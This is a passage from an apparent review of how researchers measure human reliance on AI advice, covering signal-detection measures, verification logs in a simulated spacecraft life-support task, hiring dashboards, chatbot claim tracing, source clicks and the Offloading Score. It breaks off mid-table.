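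Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors alongside inaccurate ones, so the measurement depends on which standard of fairness is used. If a hiring recommendation is unfair by one standard but fair by another, objecting to it is a hit under the first and a false alarm under the second. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

Berger and colleagues apply signal detection theory to trials where people initially disagree with an AI. The hit rate is the share of right advice that people adopt (RAIR), and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice they adopt (1 − RSR). The formulas for d′ and *c* are the same as for alarms. *c* is positive when people tend to reject advice and negative when they tend to accept it. Langer and colleagues instead define a hit as an error that the person reports. Sensitivity is the same under both definitions, but *c* changes sign, so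 readers need to check which one a study uses.

Ana's two rates are both 50%, so her d′ and *c* are both zero. Ben's are 60% and 20%, which gives a d′ of 1.10 and a *c* of 0.29. Ben therefore leans towards rejecting advice, when he should lean heavily the other way. If *q* is the share of disagreements in which the aid is right, and both errors cost the same, the best cutoff is:

best *c* = −ln[*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)] ÷ d′

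For Ben this is −1.27. He would then adopt 97% of right advice and 76% of wrong advice, and his final accuracy would rise from 72% to 81%, only one point more than if he always switched. He can spot some of the aid's errors, but this adds little to his accuracy because the aid is so often right when they disagree.

The mis-reliant benchmark assumes that people switch as often as they actually did but make perfect use of the available clues. Moving the cutoff changes only how willing they are to switch, leaving their ability as it is. This second calculation is often more practical, because telling people to accept more advice is easier than teaching them to recognise errors.

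The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled show a pattern much like Ben's. People adopted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. When they disagreed with the AI, their final answers were right only about 51% of the time, while the AI was right about 62% of the time. With the same discrimination and the best cutoff, they would have been right about 63% of the time, barely more than if they had always switched.

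The results behind these averages differ greatly between tasks. For the fake hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than people, Berger and colleagues find that people could have gained a lot just by accepting more advice. In a task from Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative. People working alone were right 88% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. Their cutoff was already close to neutral, so any large improvement would have required better discrimination. This fits the reanalysis of the law school questions, where people and the AI were also about equally accurate.

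Explanations did not consistently help people tell good advice from bad. People who were poor at a task had more to gain from advice, but they were no more inclined to accept it than people who were good at the task.

Some of the estimates are rough. Three of the studies, including the one on hotel reviews, compared separate groups with and without AI advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people switched from the difference between the groups on each case. They recorded a switch rate of zero when the difference went in the wrong direction. If advice had no effect, chance would still produce positive differences on some cases, and no negative ones would be left to offset them, so the average switch rate would be above zero. This bias could be large for the hotel reviews, because only about five people without AI help judged each one.

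Equal accuracy can also hide a difference in cutoffs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people evaluate a hypothesis for themselves. The two kinds of support led to different decision strategies, and only the second kept the amount of evidence people needed before deciding about the same as it was without AI.

How well people choose when to rely on an aid depends partly on the information it gives them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions if its confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on every kind of case. One aid is right 80% of the time and always reports the same confidence, so the person does best by always following it. Another aid is right only 75% of the time, but it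 reports high confidence in half of the cases and is right in 95% of those, compared with 55% of the rest. A person who follows this second aid only when its confidence is high will be right 82.5% of the time.

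## Checking behaviour as a measure of reliance

The measures described so far compare answers, so they cannot show whether a person looked at the evidence before deciding. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, illustrates overreliance with a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. An outcome measure would record that the doctor accepted a wrong diagnosis, but not that the doctor failed to check it. It would also class a doctor who accepts a correct diagnosis without reading it as relying appropriately, and one who examines the patient, misreads the signs and accepts a wrong diagnosis as overreliant.

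Outcomes are least informative about checking when the aid is very accurate. If an aid is right on 99 trials out of 100, a person who checks every recommendation and catches the one error gives the same answers as a person who never checks, except on that trial. A record of what each person looked at could show the difference as early as the first trial.

None of the seven most common measures in the review by Raees and Papangelis records whether people check the AI's advice. Even researchers interested in checking often measure outcomes instead. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies of AI errors by whether they examine scepticism, verification or reliance, but at least one study it counts under verification measured how often people detected the AI's errors.

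Older research has the same problem with complacency, meaning monitoring an automated system less than one should. Definitions generally require that the person monitors less often than some standard. Yet according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on the subject, researchers have often measured complacency only by missed or slowly detected errors. This measure can count attentive people as complacent, because they can miss errors too.

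### The life-support experiments

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology recorded checking directly. One of its members was Dietrich Manzey, who also worked on the chemical-plant experiment described earlier. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a spacecraft, which normally regulates oxygen, pressure and other conditions by itself. Occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor fails, and then:

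1. A red light comes on, and the aid displays a diagnosis.
2. The student can check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings. Each stays hidden until the student clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds.
3. The student sends a repair order, which may or may not follow the aid's diagnosis.
4. The repair takes 60 seconds. If the order was right, the light turns green. Otherwise it stays red, and the student has to find the real fault.

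Because every reading requires a click, the computer's log shows which ones a student opened between the alarm and the repair order. The researchers turn this into a score from 0 to 1:

verification score = necessary readings opened ÷ all necessary readings

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) distinguish "relevant" readings, which are useful for checking a diagnosis, from the smaller set of "necessary" ones, without which nobody could be sure of it. They analysed every fault in advance to decide which readings were necessary. The simplest faults have two necessary readings and moderately complex ones have three or four. The hardest also have two, but the student must make two adjustments to the system as well to tell the fault from a similar one, and these count towards the score.

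An average score may not show how many diagnoses a person properly tested. Suppose testing each diagnosis requires opening four readings. One student always opens three of them, while another opens all four for three-quarters of the faults and none for the rest. Both score 75%, but the second student can catch a wrong diagnosis three times out of four, while the first may never catch one if they skip the reading that reveals the error.

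### When incomplete checking is reasonable

The researchers had told the students to check every diagnosis, so a score below 1 means that a student did not fully follow the instructions. It doesn't follow that the student was complacent, because checking takes time that might be better spent elsewhere. Let *e* be the probability that the aid is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong diagnosis and *k* the cost of a check. If a check always reveals an error, it is worthwhile when:

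*e* × *L* > *k*

Someone who knows nothing about an aid and then sees it make 18 correct diagnoses in a row might use Laplace's rule of succession to put the chance of an error next time at 1 in 20 ((0 + 1) ÷ (18 + 2)). If a check takes 20 seconds, it saves time on average only if a missed error loses more than 400 seconds. In the simulation, a wrong repair order delayed the student by 60 seconds plus the time to find the right one, probably well under 400 seconds altogether. A student could therefore defend skipping the check on time alone, but not if a real crew's oxygen were at stake.

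Checking only some of the available readings can also make sense, because the first may rule out most other faults and leave little for later ones to add. Even an ideal observer of many gauges will miss an occasional failure, because nobody can look at all of them at once. A missed failure is therefore weak evidence of complacency unless researchers also know how often the person should have looked.

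The standard used to judge checking affects the result. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students opened fewer and fewer of the relevant readings over two hours with the aid, but they kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. The researchers interpret this as students learning to check efficiently. If the researchers had scored only relevant readings, the students would have seemed increasingly complacent.

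### Does less checking predict more errors?

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) found that students who followed a false diagnosis had checked the aid's earlier diagnoses less than those who rejected it. The analysis covered 23 students who worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The aid diagnosed 11 faults correctly, gave no alarm for two and misdiagnosed the last one. Seventeen students (74%) followed the false diagnosis. During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, these students had opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for the six who later rejected the false diagnosis.

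The reported test statistic implies a gap of about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, though six people is a small group. The scores come from before the error, so they predict it. If the researchers had scored only the final fault, a low score could have reflected something unusual about that fault.

The same experiment measured checking while the alarm was silent by counting how many readings students opened per minute in the two minutes before a fault. Half the students had seen the aid miss two faults during training, while the rest had only heard that it might fail. Those who had seen the misses opened 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 18% of the students who had seen it fail in training overlooked the fault too, compared with 80% of the others.

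But the students who overlooked that fault had not checked significantly less beforehand than those who noticed it. The training also had no effect on how thoroughly students checked the aid's diagnoses, or on how many followed the false one. People can evidently be careful when an aid reports no fault but still check its advice carelessly, much as compliance with alarms can differ from reliance on their absence.

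Later experiments found a weaker link between checking and errors. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. At the end of the fourth 40-minute block, the aid gave its first false diagnosis. Eighteen of the 42 (43%) followed it, while one of the 14 unaided students (7%) misdiagnosed the same fault, so the aid probably caused most of the errors. But verification scores did not differ significantly between students who followed the false diagnosis and those who rejected it.

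The second experiment tested 88 students with only the most automated version of the aid, which carried out the repair itself once the student confirmed the diagnosis. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported results from the same 88 students, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

| Experiment | Followed the false diagnosis | Of these, had opened everything necessary |
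|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 (74%) | about 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 (43%) | 11 (61%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 5 (45%) |

Across the last two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed a false diagnosis had opened all the readings that contradicted it. We would also need to know how many of the other students had opened them all to measure how much this protected against error. Even if all 24 students who rejected the false diagnosis in the first of these experiments had done so, 11 of the 35 students who checked everything (31%) would still have followed it. The same calculation for the second experiment gives a minimum error rate of 6% among students who checked everything.

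The scores may have predicted errors better in 2008 because they varied more. Students in 2008 opened 60% of the relevant readings on average, whereas most students in 2012 opened nearly all the necessary ones, which left little variation to explain who made the error. The two scores also count different sets of readings, so the averages aren't comparable. In another 2008 experiment by the group, 21% of the 24 participants followed a false diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues report that these people, too, had generally checked less than they should have.

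The second experiment also tested whether seeing the aid fail makes people more careful. Half the students received a false diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 followed another false diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail (p < 0.03).

In the two groups that worked with the aid longest, students who had seen it fail opened 97% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92%. This difference lasted the whole session, although trust ratings largely recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses.

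Manzey and colleagues conclude that the extra checking made errors less likely, but their figures give little support to that conclusion. In the two groups whose checking they compared, two of the 22 students who had seen the aid fail followed the final false diagnosis, compared with three of the 22 who had not seen it fail. Nearly all of the overall difference came from the groups that had worked with the aid for only half an hour, where none of the students who had seen it fail followed the false diagnosis and six of the others did.

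### Looking at the evidence without noticing it

In the second experiment, the researchers examined how someone could open a reading that contradicts the aid and still follow the aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, then asked the student what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and what those readings showed.

Five students had opened all the necessary readings and still followed the aid's false diagnosis. Four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low, and one couldn't recall how two readings were related. Only the fifth knew that the data contradicted the diagnosis, but gave no clear reason for following it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

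Reichenbach and colleagues use "looking-but-not-seeing" to describe checking the information without noticing that it contradicts the advice. They distinguish this from skipping the check and from noticing the contradiction but discounting it. All three lead to the same final answer, so an error-trial rate cannot separate them. A verification score identifies only the students who skipped something. The remedies presumably differ too, since telling students to open more gauges would not have helped those who had already opened them all.

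The evidence that people look at information without taking it in comes from very few people and has other explanations. The aid's diagnosis implied a normal nitrogen flow, so the three students may have paid no attention to the gauge, read it as they expected, or misremembered it after committing to the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues consider biased reading unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings were unambiguous, but a memory test given after the decision can't rule it out.

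Viewing times from the first experiment fit the idea that these students did not notice the contradiction. When the aid gave the false diagnosis, students who rejected it spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who followed it spent the same time as usual. The two groups had spent equally long on each reading while the aid was right. Viewing times during the false diagnosis therefore showed who had noticed the conflict, but earlier viewing times could not have predicted who would miss it.

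### Gaze, response times and second tasks

A click shows that someone asked for a reading, but not that they looked at it. Hiding the evidence behind clicks also makes checking more work, so people may check less than they would if every gauge were visible.

Eye tracking avoids this problem because the evidence can stay visible. Researchers mark an area of the screen and record how often and how long a person looks at it. They usually interpret frequent looks at what the automation is doing as a sign of low trust. According to the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, such looks are informative only when trust is at issue. A pilot may look at the altimeter because she needs to know her altitude, whatever she thinks of the autopilot. The review adds that attempts to infer trust from the location and pattern of eye movements have given inconsistent results.

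In *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024) combined gaze data with system logs in a simulated task of judging alarms. They wanted an alternative to existing trust measures, which they describe as intrusive, subjective and sporadic. Gaze data can be collected throughout a task without interrupting it, but they cannot show what a person took in. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots looked at the display showing their flight system's mode and still got the mode wrong.

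Response time is the easiest measure to collect. If someone accepts advice faster than anyone could read the evidence, they cannot have checked it properly. A slow response is harder to interpret because it may reflect checking, hesitation or time spent on something else.

Even a difference between randomly assigned groups can be ambiguous. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students with the most automated aid took 20.9 seconds to get from the alarm to the correct repair order, compared with about 28.4 seconds for students with the other two versions. All three versions gave the same diagnoses, so the researchers conclude that students with the most automated aid accepted them more quickly. But those students only had to confirm the diagnosis, while the others had to send the repair order themselves, which may explain part of the difference.

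The log provides better evidence that these students checked less, but only for the hardest faults, where they completed significantly fewer of the necessary steps than the other groups. Most opened the readings but skipped the adjustments to the system. For simpler faults, the three groups checked about equally.

Performance on a second task can show how much attention the main task leaves free, as tracking error did in the alarm experiment by Dixon and colleagues. The students in the life-support simulation also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. With the aid, they recorded the level on time more often, but their response to the icon did not change reliably. Whether the aid appeared to free their attention therefore depended on which of these two tasks was measured.

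Better performance on a second task doesn't necessarily mean less checking. The most automated aid also took over the manual work of stabilising the system, which would free attention even if students checked every diagnosis.

How much people check can also depend on what else they have to do. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. An experiment in which people have nothing else to do may therefore overestimate how carefully they would check the same aid at work.

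### Checking an AI's ranking of job applicants

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to hiring. They asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated each applicant's suitability, supposedly with AI. They planted three errors for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it had not recognised an academic title.

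Participants could choose from the overview page alone. To find the errors, they had to open the applicants' profiles, which led to more detailed pages and then to a transcript of each applicant's conversation with a chatbot. The researchers recorded the time, clicks and number of pages opened at each level.

People who spent more time on the profiles and their detailed pages, or opened more of them, chose more of the right applicants. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.49, so each measure accounted for between 8% and 24% of the variation in correct choices. The correlations were weaker, from 0.12 to 0.23, for the chatbot transcripts, which could not reveal the planted errors.

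Conscientious or able participants may both check more and choose better, so these correlations don't show that checking improved the choices. The study partly tested this by randomly assigning some participants to read a warning that the system could make errors and that they should verify its assessments. For the first job, these participants opened an average of 15.2 detailed profile pages, compared with 8.3 for people who read only basic instructions. They chose an average of 4.39 of the five right applicants, compared with 4.10, but this difference was not significant.

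Kupfer and colleagues conclude that the warning led to more checking but not to better choices. The result is also compatible with a real benefit. If the correlation between opening these pages and choosing well were entirely causal, the extra pages would have raised the score by about 0.26, close to the observed difference of 0.29. With about 30 people per group and scores already above four out of five, the experiment could not reliably detect an effect that small. For the second job, however, the warned group again opened more pages but scored slightly lower (4.39 against 4.46).

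The recorded times need some caution because those for the first job look like a misprint. The results table gives the warned group 121 seconds on the profiles and the comparison group 234 seconds, yet the warned group made more clicks and opened more pages there and, according to the text, tended to check more on every measure.

Display design can also affect how long people take. People who saw a single suitability score spent 106 seconds on the overview for the first job, while those who saw three separate ratings spent 181 seconds. The second group had more to read, so the extra time does not necessarily mean they checked more carefully.

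Unlike the Berlin group, Kupfer and colleagues did not define how much checking was enough. They treated less time, fewer clicks and fewer pages as more automation bias, so a participant who went straight to the missing qualification would score as more biased than one who looked through every page. They also excluded four people who had worked unusually fast on both jobs. These people may not have taken the task seriously, or they may have accepted the dashboard's ratings without checking them.

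## Measuring reliance on AI systems that answer in free text

The students in the life-support simulation received one diagnosis per fault and could accept or reject it. A person planning a trip with a chatbot may send a dozen messages and receive several pages of suggestions, some of them wrong, and no single sentence in the replies counts as the advice. People also often start with a question instead of an opinion, so there is no initial answer to compare with the final one. For some requests, such as how to word an apology, nobody can say which answer is right.

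Ibrahim and colleagues argue that three assumptions behind the older measures don't hold for language models. The first is that there is a clear moment of decision, but in a conversation each reply can shape how the person frames the next question. The second is that advice is either right or wrong, but a person may accept the general direction of a reply and reject one of its facts. The third is that the standard of success is fixed, but it differs between fixing code and choosing a career. If a model recommends option A, and the user accepts its argument but picks option B, it is unclear whether the user relied on the model.

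The paper proposes measuring reliance at several levels, from single words to whole topics, and recording how people check replies. It also proposes judging reliance by its outcome. Overreliance means relying on the model and not achieving the desired result, while underreliance means not relying on it and failing when success required relying on it. Only the second definition considers what would have happened otherwise, so a job applicant who follows excellent advice and loses to a stronger candidate would count as overreliant.

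Ibrahim and colleagues concede that evidence of harm from overreliance on language models is thin, and attribute this partly to a lack of valid measures. That may be right, but a lack of measurements is equally consistent with there being little overreliance. They also expect overreliance to persist with future models, because errors become harder to spot as replies become more convincing.

### Scoring the final answer

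The simplest substitute is to ask questions with known answers and count how often people agree with the AI's right and wrong replies. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard questions with two possible answers. Each question came with a reply prepared in advance, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the reply included an explanation and links to sources.

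| Reply contained | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| All three | 80% | 77% |

When the reply contained only an answer, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot study, so most participants would probably have answered wrongly without help. As with simpler aids, measuring reliance by agreement counts shared misconceptions as reliance. Comparing the kinds of reply is safer because every participant saw all of them. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, while explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

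Agreement rates can also miss reliance on replies that are partly right. One reply included the false claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Someone who used those figures to work out that the share is about half, and so answered "no", relied on part of the reply, but the agreement rate counts that as no reliance. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself in this way, and 83% of the time when it didn't.

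Researchers can still measure the switch rate if they ask participants for an initial answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) collects this answer before participants chat with an assistant, and compares the chat with a one-line message that states the assistant's answer. The comparison can show whether conversation persuades people more than a bare recommendation does. Asking for an initial answer wouldn't work for an essay or a travel plan, because nobody has a first version to record.

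Replies prepared in advance also remove the effect of how people word their questions. With a live chatbot, a leading question can produce a different reply from a neutral one. Someone who asks vague questions may get worse replies and so seem more overreliant than a skilled user who is no more careful.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) separately measures how often people rely on confidently worded replies (65% of the time on average) and how often a model is confidently wrong. It multiplies the two rates to get "overreliance risk", which was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The figure therefore describes the model at least as much as its users. Multiplying the rates also assumes that people rely on confident errors as often as on other confident replies. If they can spot some of the errors, the true risk is lower.

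### When people choose whether to ask

Most experiments show advice on every trial, but chatbot users decide when to ask for it, which can distort any measure of how often they follow it. Suppose someone faces six questions and knows the answers to two. With nothing at stake, they ask the chatbot about all six and follow its advice only on the four they don't know, or 67% of the time. With money at stake, they ask only about those four and follow the advice every time, so the measured rate rises to 100% even though their six answers are the same in both cases.

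It helps to report the two decisions separately:

share of questions on which the person uses the advice = share on which they ask × share of those on which they follow it

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, for which the AI's advice was nearly always wrong by design. In two of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked for advice less often than participants with no money at stake (4.93 against 5.44 times in one experiment, 4.53 against 5.27 in the other). They also answered more accurately, which Marcoccia and colleagues at first attribute to their asking for advice less often.

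In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, so nobody could avoid it by not asking. Stakes still raised accuracy from 7% to 14%, so people must have become more willing to reject advice they had already seen. Showing the advice to everyone removes the confound, but this design resembles a search page with an AI summary more than a chatbot that people open when they want help.

Participants could also answer "I don't know". In the fourth of the five experiments, without stakes, they did so for 32% of questions when they had no access to advice and for 2% when they could ask for it. The share of right answers fell from 28% to 11%. A first answer of "I don't know" is neither right nor wrong, so it fits none of the eight patterns. If participants had to pick an answer, a study would record a guess instead and could not show that access to advice made them less willing to admit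 ignorance.

The same selection problem is worse in logs of everyday use, because they include only the times someone chose to use the tool.

### Tracing claims into the finished work

For longer texts, researchers can split a reply into separate claims and see which ones survive. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, asked 77 people to summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot that passed on false claims. There were 11 such claims for the article and 20 for the trip. The score is:

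claim score = false claims in the person's text ÷ all planted false claims

This measure can count an error as caught when the person only left out that part of the text. Someone who pastes the first half of the chatbot's summary without reading it might keep five of the 11 errors and score 45%. A more careful person who uses the whole summary and corrects five errors keeps six and scores 55%. The denominator also includes errors the person never saw, such as a false museum price when a traveller never asks about museum prices. A fairer denominator would include only false claims that the person saw, on subjects that their text covers.

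In a third task, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without it. Liu and colleagues measured how much further each participant's ranking was from the experts' with the chatbot than without it. They rescaled these differences so that the lowest in the sample became 0 and the highest became 1. On that scale, a person the chatbot didn't affect can look moderately overreliant. For example, if the differences ran from −20 to 60, a difference of 0 would become a score of 0.25.

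The team also logged clicks, scrolling and typing to find behaviour associated with high scores. In the trip task, people with high scores typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, compared with one to three times for people with low scores. Part of that link is automatic, since pasting a passage also pastes any false claims in it. Some people with low scores read the task closely before turning to the chatbot, which is a more informative pattern. But the team sorted behaviour into 154 clusters before selecting the most consistent ones, and one of the patterns is based on seven people, so these results need replication.

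### Counting the text or code that people keep

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing the model's text with the person's final version. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from one gives the share kept:

share kept = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

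Suppose a model writes "The drug is safe during pregnancy" and a doctor inserts "not" before "safe". The edit adds 4 characters, for a total of 37, so the share kept is 1 − 4 ÷ 37, or 89%, although the doctor has rejected the claim. Someone who rewrites the original sentence in their own words has a much lower share but still passes on the error. Scores for similarity of meaning, which Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest, handle rewording better. Neither score shows whether a person checked every sentence and found nothing to change or read none of them.

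The largest logs come from programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code, from developers who agreed to share their logs. Developers kept 59% of the code that the agents produced. They kept 65% in sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project, a style known as vibe coding, and 56% in sessions where the developer and the agent both wrote some of the code.

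Baumann and colleagues warn that the higher figure could reflect better code or less scrutiny. The definition of vibe coding may also contribute, since a session in which the developer replaces much of the agent's work by hand is counted in the other category. Other evidence from the sessions is mixed. Vibe-coded changes introduced about three times as many security flaws per line as jointly written ones, which suggests less scrutiny. But users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts in both kinds of session.

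Code that stays in a project for months is even harder to interpret, since it may have lasted because it works or because nobody has looked at it again. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that developers modified code from the agent Devin sooner than human code. Only three of the 22 showed a difference once the researchers accounted for lines in the same project often changing together, and about as many did when the labels were randomly shuffled. For agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, the code tended to last longer than human code, and the choice of method changed the size of the difference but rarely its direction.

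### Source clicks and follow-up questions

Chatbots and search engines often link to sources, and a click suggests that the person wanted to check the reply or read more. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the reply was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time and those who didn't were right 24% of the time. People chose whether to click, so part of the gap may reflect greater care or ability among those who did. Clicking is also weak evidence of a successful check, because when the reply was wrong, most answers given after clicking were wrong too.

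People click much less in everyday searches. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, which included 68,879 Google searches. When a page had an AI summary, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits and on an ordinary result in 8%. When a page had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

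Chapekis and colleagues inferred these clicks by checking whether the next address a person visited matched a link on the page. They collected the pages in April, by which time a summary may have cited different sources, and recorded at most three sources per summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, a shorter report on the same data, explains that visits to any other site counted as leaving Google, so someone who checked a summary by typing in a trusted site's address would not appear to have checked it. The low click rate also doesn't indicate overreliance when the question was trivial. The researchers make no causal claim because searches that produce summaries differ from those that don't, although the differences in user behavior remained after they adjusted for the length and form of the query.

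Hovering over a reference can be a smaller sign of interest than clicking on it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even for the chatbot whose references attracted the most attention, the students hovered over about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Ouyang and Narechania acknowledge that hovering can be accidental and that a student can read a reference without moving the cursor.

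People may ask follow-up questions because they doubt a reply, but also because they are curious or the reply was incomplete. Kim and colleagues asked participants whether they would want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was right, 71% said yes if the reply gave only an answer, and 13% if it also gave an explanation and sources. When the answer was wrong, the figures were 65% and 26%. Whether participants wanted to ask more depended mainly on how much the reply had left out. People can also ask a sceptical question and then accept a bad reply to it. Liu and colleagues found that some highly overreliant participants hesitated before asking the chatbot, then adopted what it told them.

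### The Offloading Score

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure how much of the work a person hands to the AI instead of what happens to its output. Four of the authors also worked on the 2025 paper by Ibrahim and colleagues. They calculate the score as follows:

1. A recording tool logs keystrokes and clicks and takes screenshots while the person works.
2. Software divides the recording wherever the screen changes noticeably. Language models describe each segment and group the segments into steps, such as "review CSS rules". The result is a workflow of *n* steps.
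3. A language model, GPT-5.2, marks the steps that involved AI.
4. For each of these, the model sees the surrounding steps and writes the sequence that an average person would have needed without AI, at the same level of detail.
5. Replacing every AI-assisted step with its sequence gives an imagined workflow of *m* steps.

The score is the share of steps that the person saved:

offloading score = (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*

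Suppose a developer takes 100 steps, ten of them with AI, and each of those ten would have taken six steps by hand. Without AI, the work would have taken *m* = 90 + 60 = 150 steps. The AI saved 50 steps, so the score is 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. If the developer takes another 50 unaided steps to test the code, the score falls to 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. A lower score seems right for testing, but 50 steps spent adjusting colours by hand would lower it just as much.

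To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues recruited 40 freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research suggests that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The offloading score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four (p = 0.018). The share of code that came from the AI also differed, at 15% and 5%, but not significantly (p = 0.072). Self-reported mental effort was almost the same in both groups.

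The result supports the simulation less than it appears to, because the plain share of steps that involved AI also distinguished the groups (16.4% against 9.7%, p = 0.03), and calculating that share doesn't require imagining a workflow without AI. The average number of AI-assisted steps was nearly equal, at 17 with one hour and 18 with four, while unaided steps averaged 132 and 157. The higher score may therefore partly reflect that developers with less time took fewer unaided steps.

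Other checks support parts of the procedure. Twenty participants each rated the plausibility of five imagined alternatives to their own AI-assisted steps. More than 85% of the alternatives received at least a 3 out of 5, the midpoint of the scale, and over 60% received a 4 or 5. Using a different model or rewording the steps also barely changed the distribution of scores, though individuals' scores may still have changed.

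In a further test, the researchers replaced 5%, 10% and 20% of the AI-assisted steps with the imagined unaided ones, and the average score fell by 6.9%, 9.0% and 12.9%. The score had to fall, because each replacement raises *n* and leaves *m* unchanged. If every step saved about the same amount of work, the score should have fallen by about 5%, 10% and 20%.

### Is saved effort overreliance?

A calculator saves nearly all the steps of a long division, but few people would call using one overreliance. Padmakumar and colleagues accept that a high score isn't bad in itself and that whether it shows overreliance depends on the person's goal. They used understanding one's own code as an example goal. After the task, developers answered ten questions about how their application worked, and a language model graded the answers against the code.

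Developers with higher offloading scores understood their code slightly less well, but the correlation was only −0.145, or about 2% of the variation. It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers excluded the 30% of developers who combined moderate or high scores with good understanding. The researchers chose this group from the same graph, and removing the points that least fit a downward line always makes the correlation look stronger. The overreliance threshold they derived from the remaining developers is therefore an illustration and needs testing on new people.

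Five of the 11 excluded developers said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with the model to avoid being limited to one line of thinking. The score compares them with an average person who could have done the work by hand, so it counts as saved some steps that they might not have been able to take. A developer in that position can get a high score while still learning.

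Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a single failure of judgment, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting AI replace one's thinking and learning. The Offloading Score seems closer to the second. A developer who hands over most of a task but tests the result thoroughly can have a high score without accepting any errors. Someone can also introduce a serious flaw by pasting in a single line unread, with a score near zero. To find out whether offloading weakens skills, researchers would have to test people later without the tool, and this experiment included no such test.

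## Whether the person answers before or after seeing the advice

Experimenters can find out what people would have done alone by asking them for an answer before they see the advice, or by giving the same task to other people who never see it. A log of someone's work with an AI doesn't contain this information.

### What each design can measure

A sequential design records each person's answer before and after they see the advice. Before giving a final prediction, participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment also had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted. This made them read the advice, so the experiment can't measure how many would have ignored it.

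A concurrent design records only the final answer, but researchers can also collect unaided answers from other people or from the same people on other trials.

| Measure | Sequential | Concurrent | Concurrent plus unaided group |
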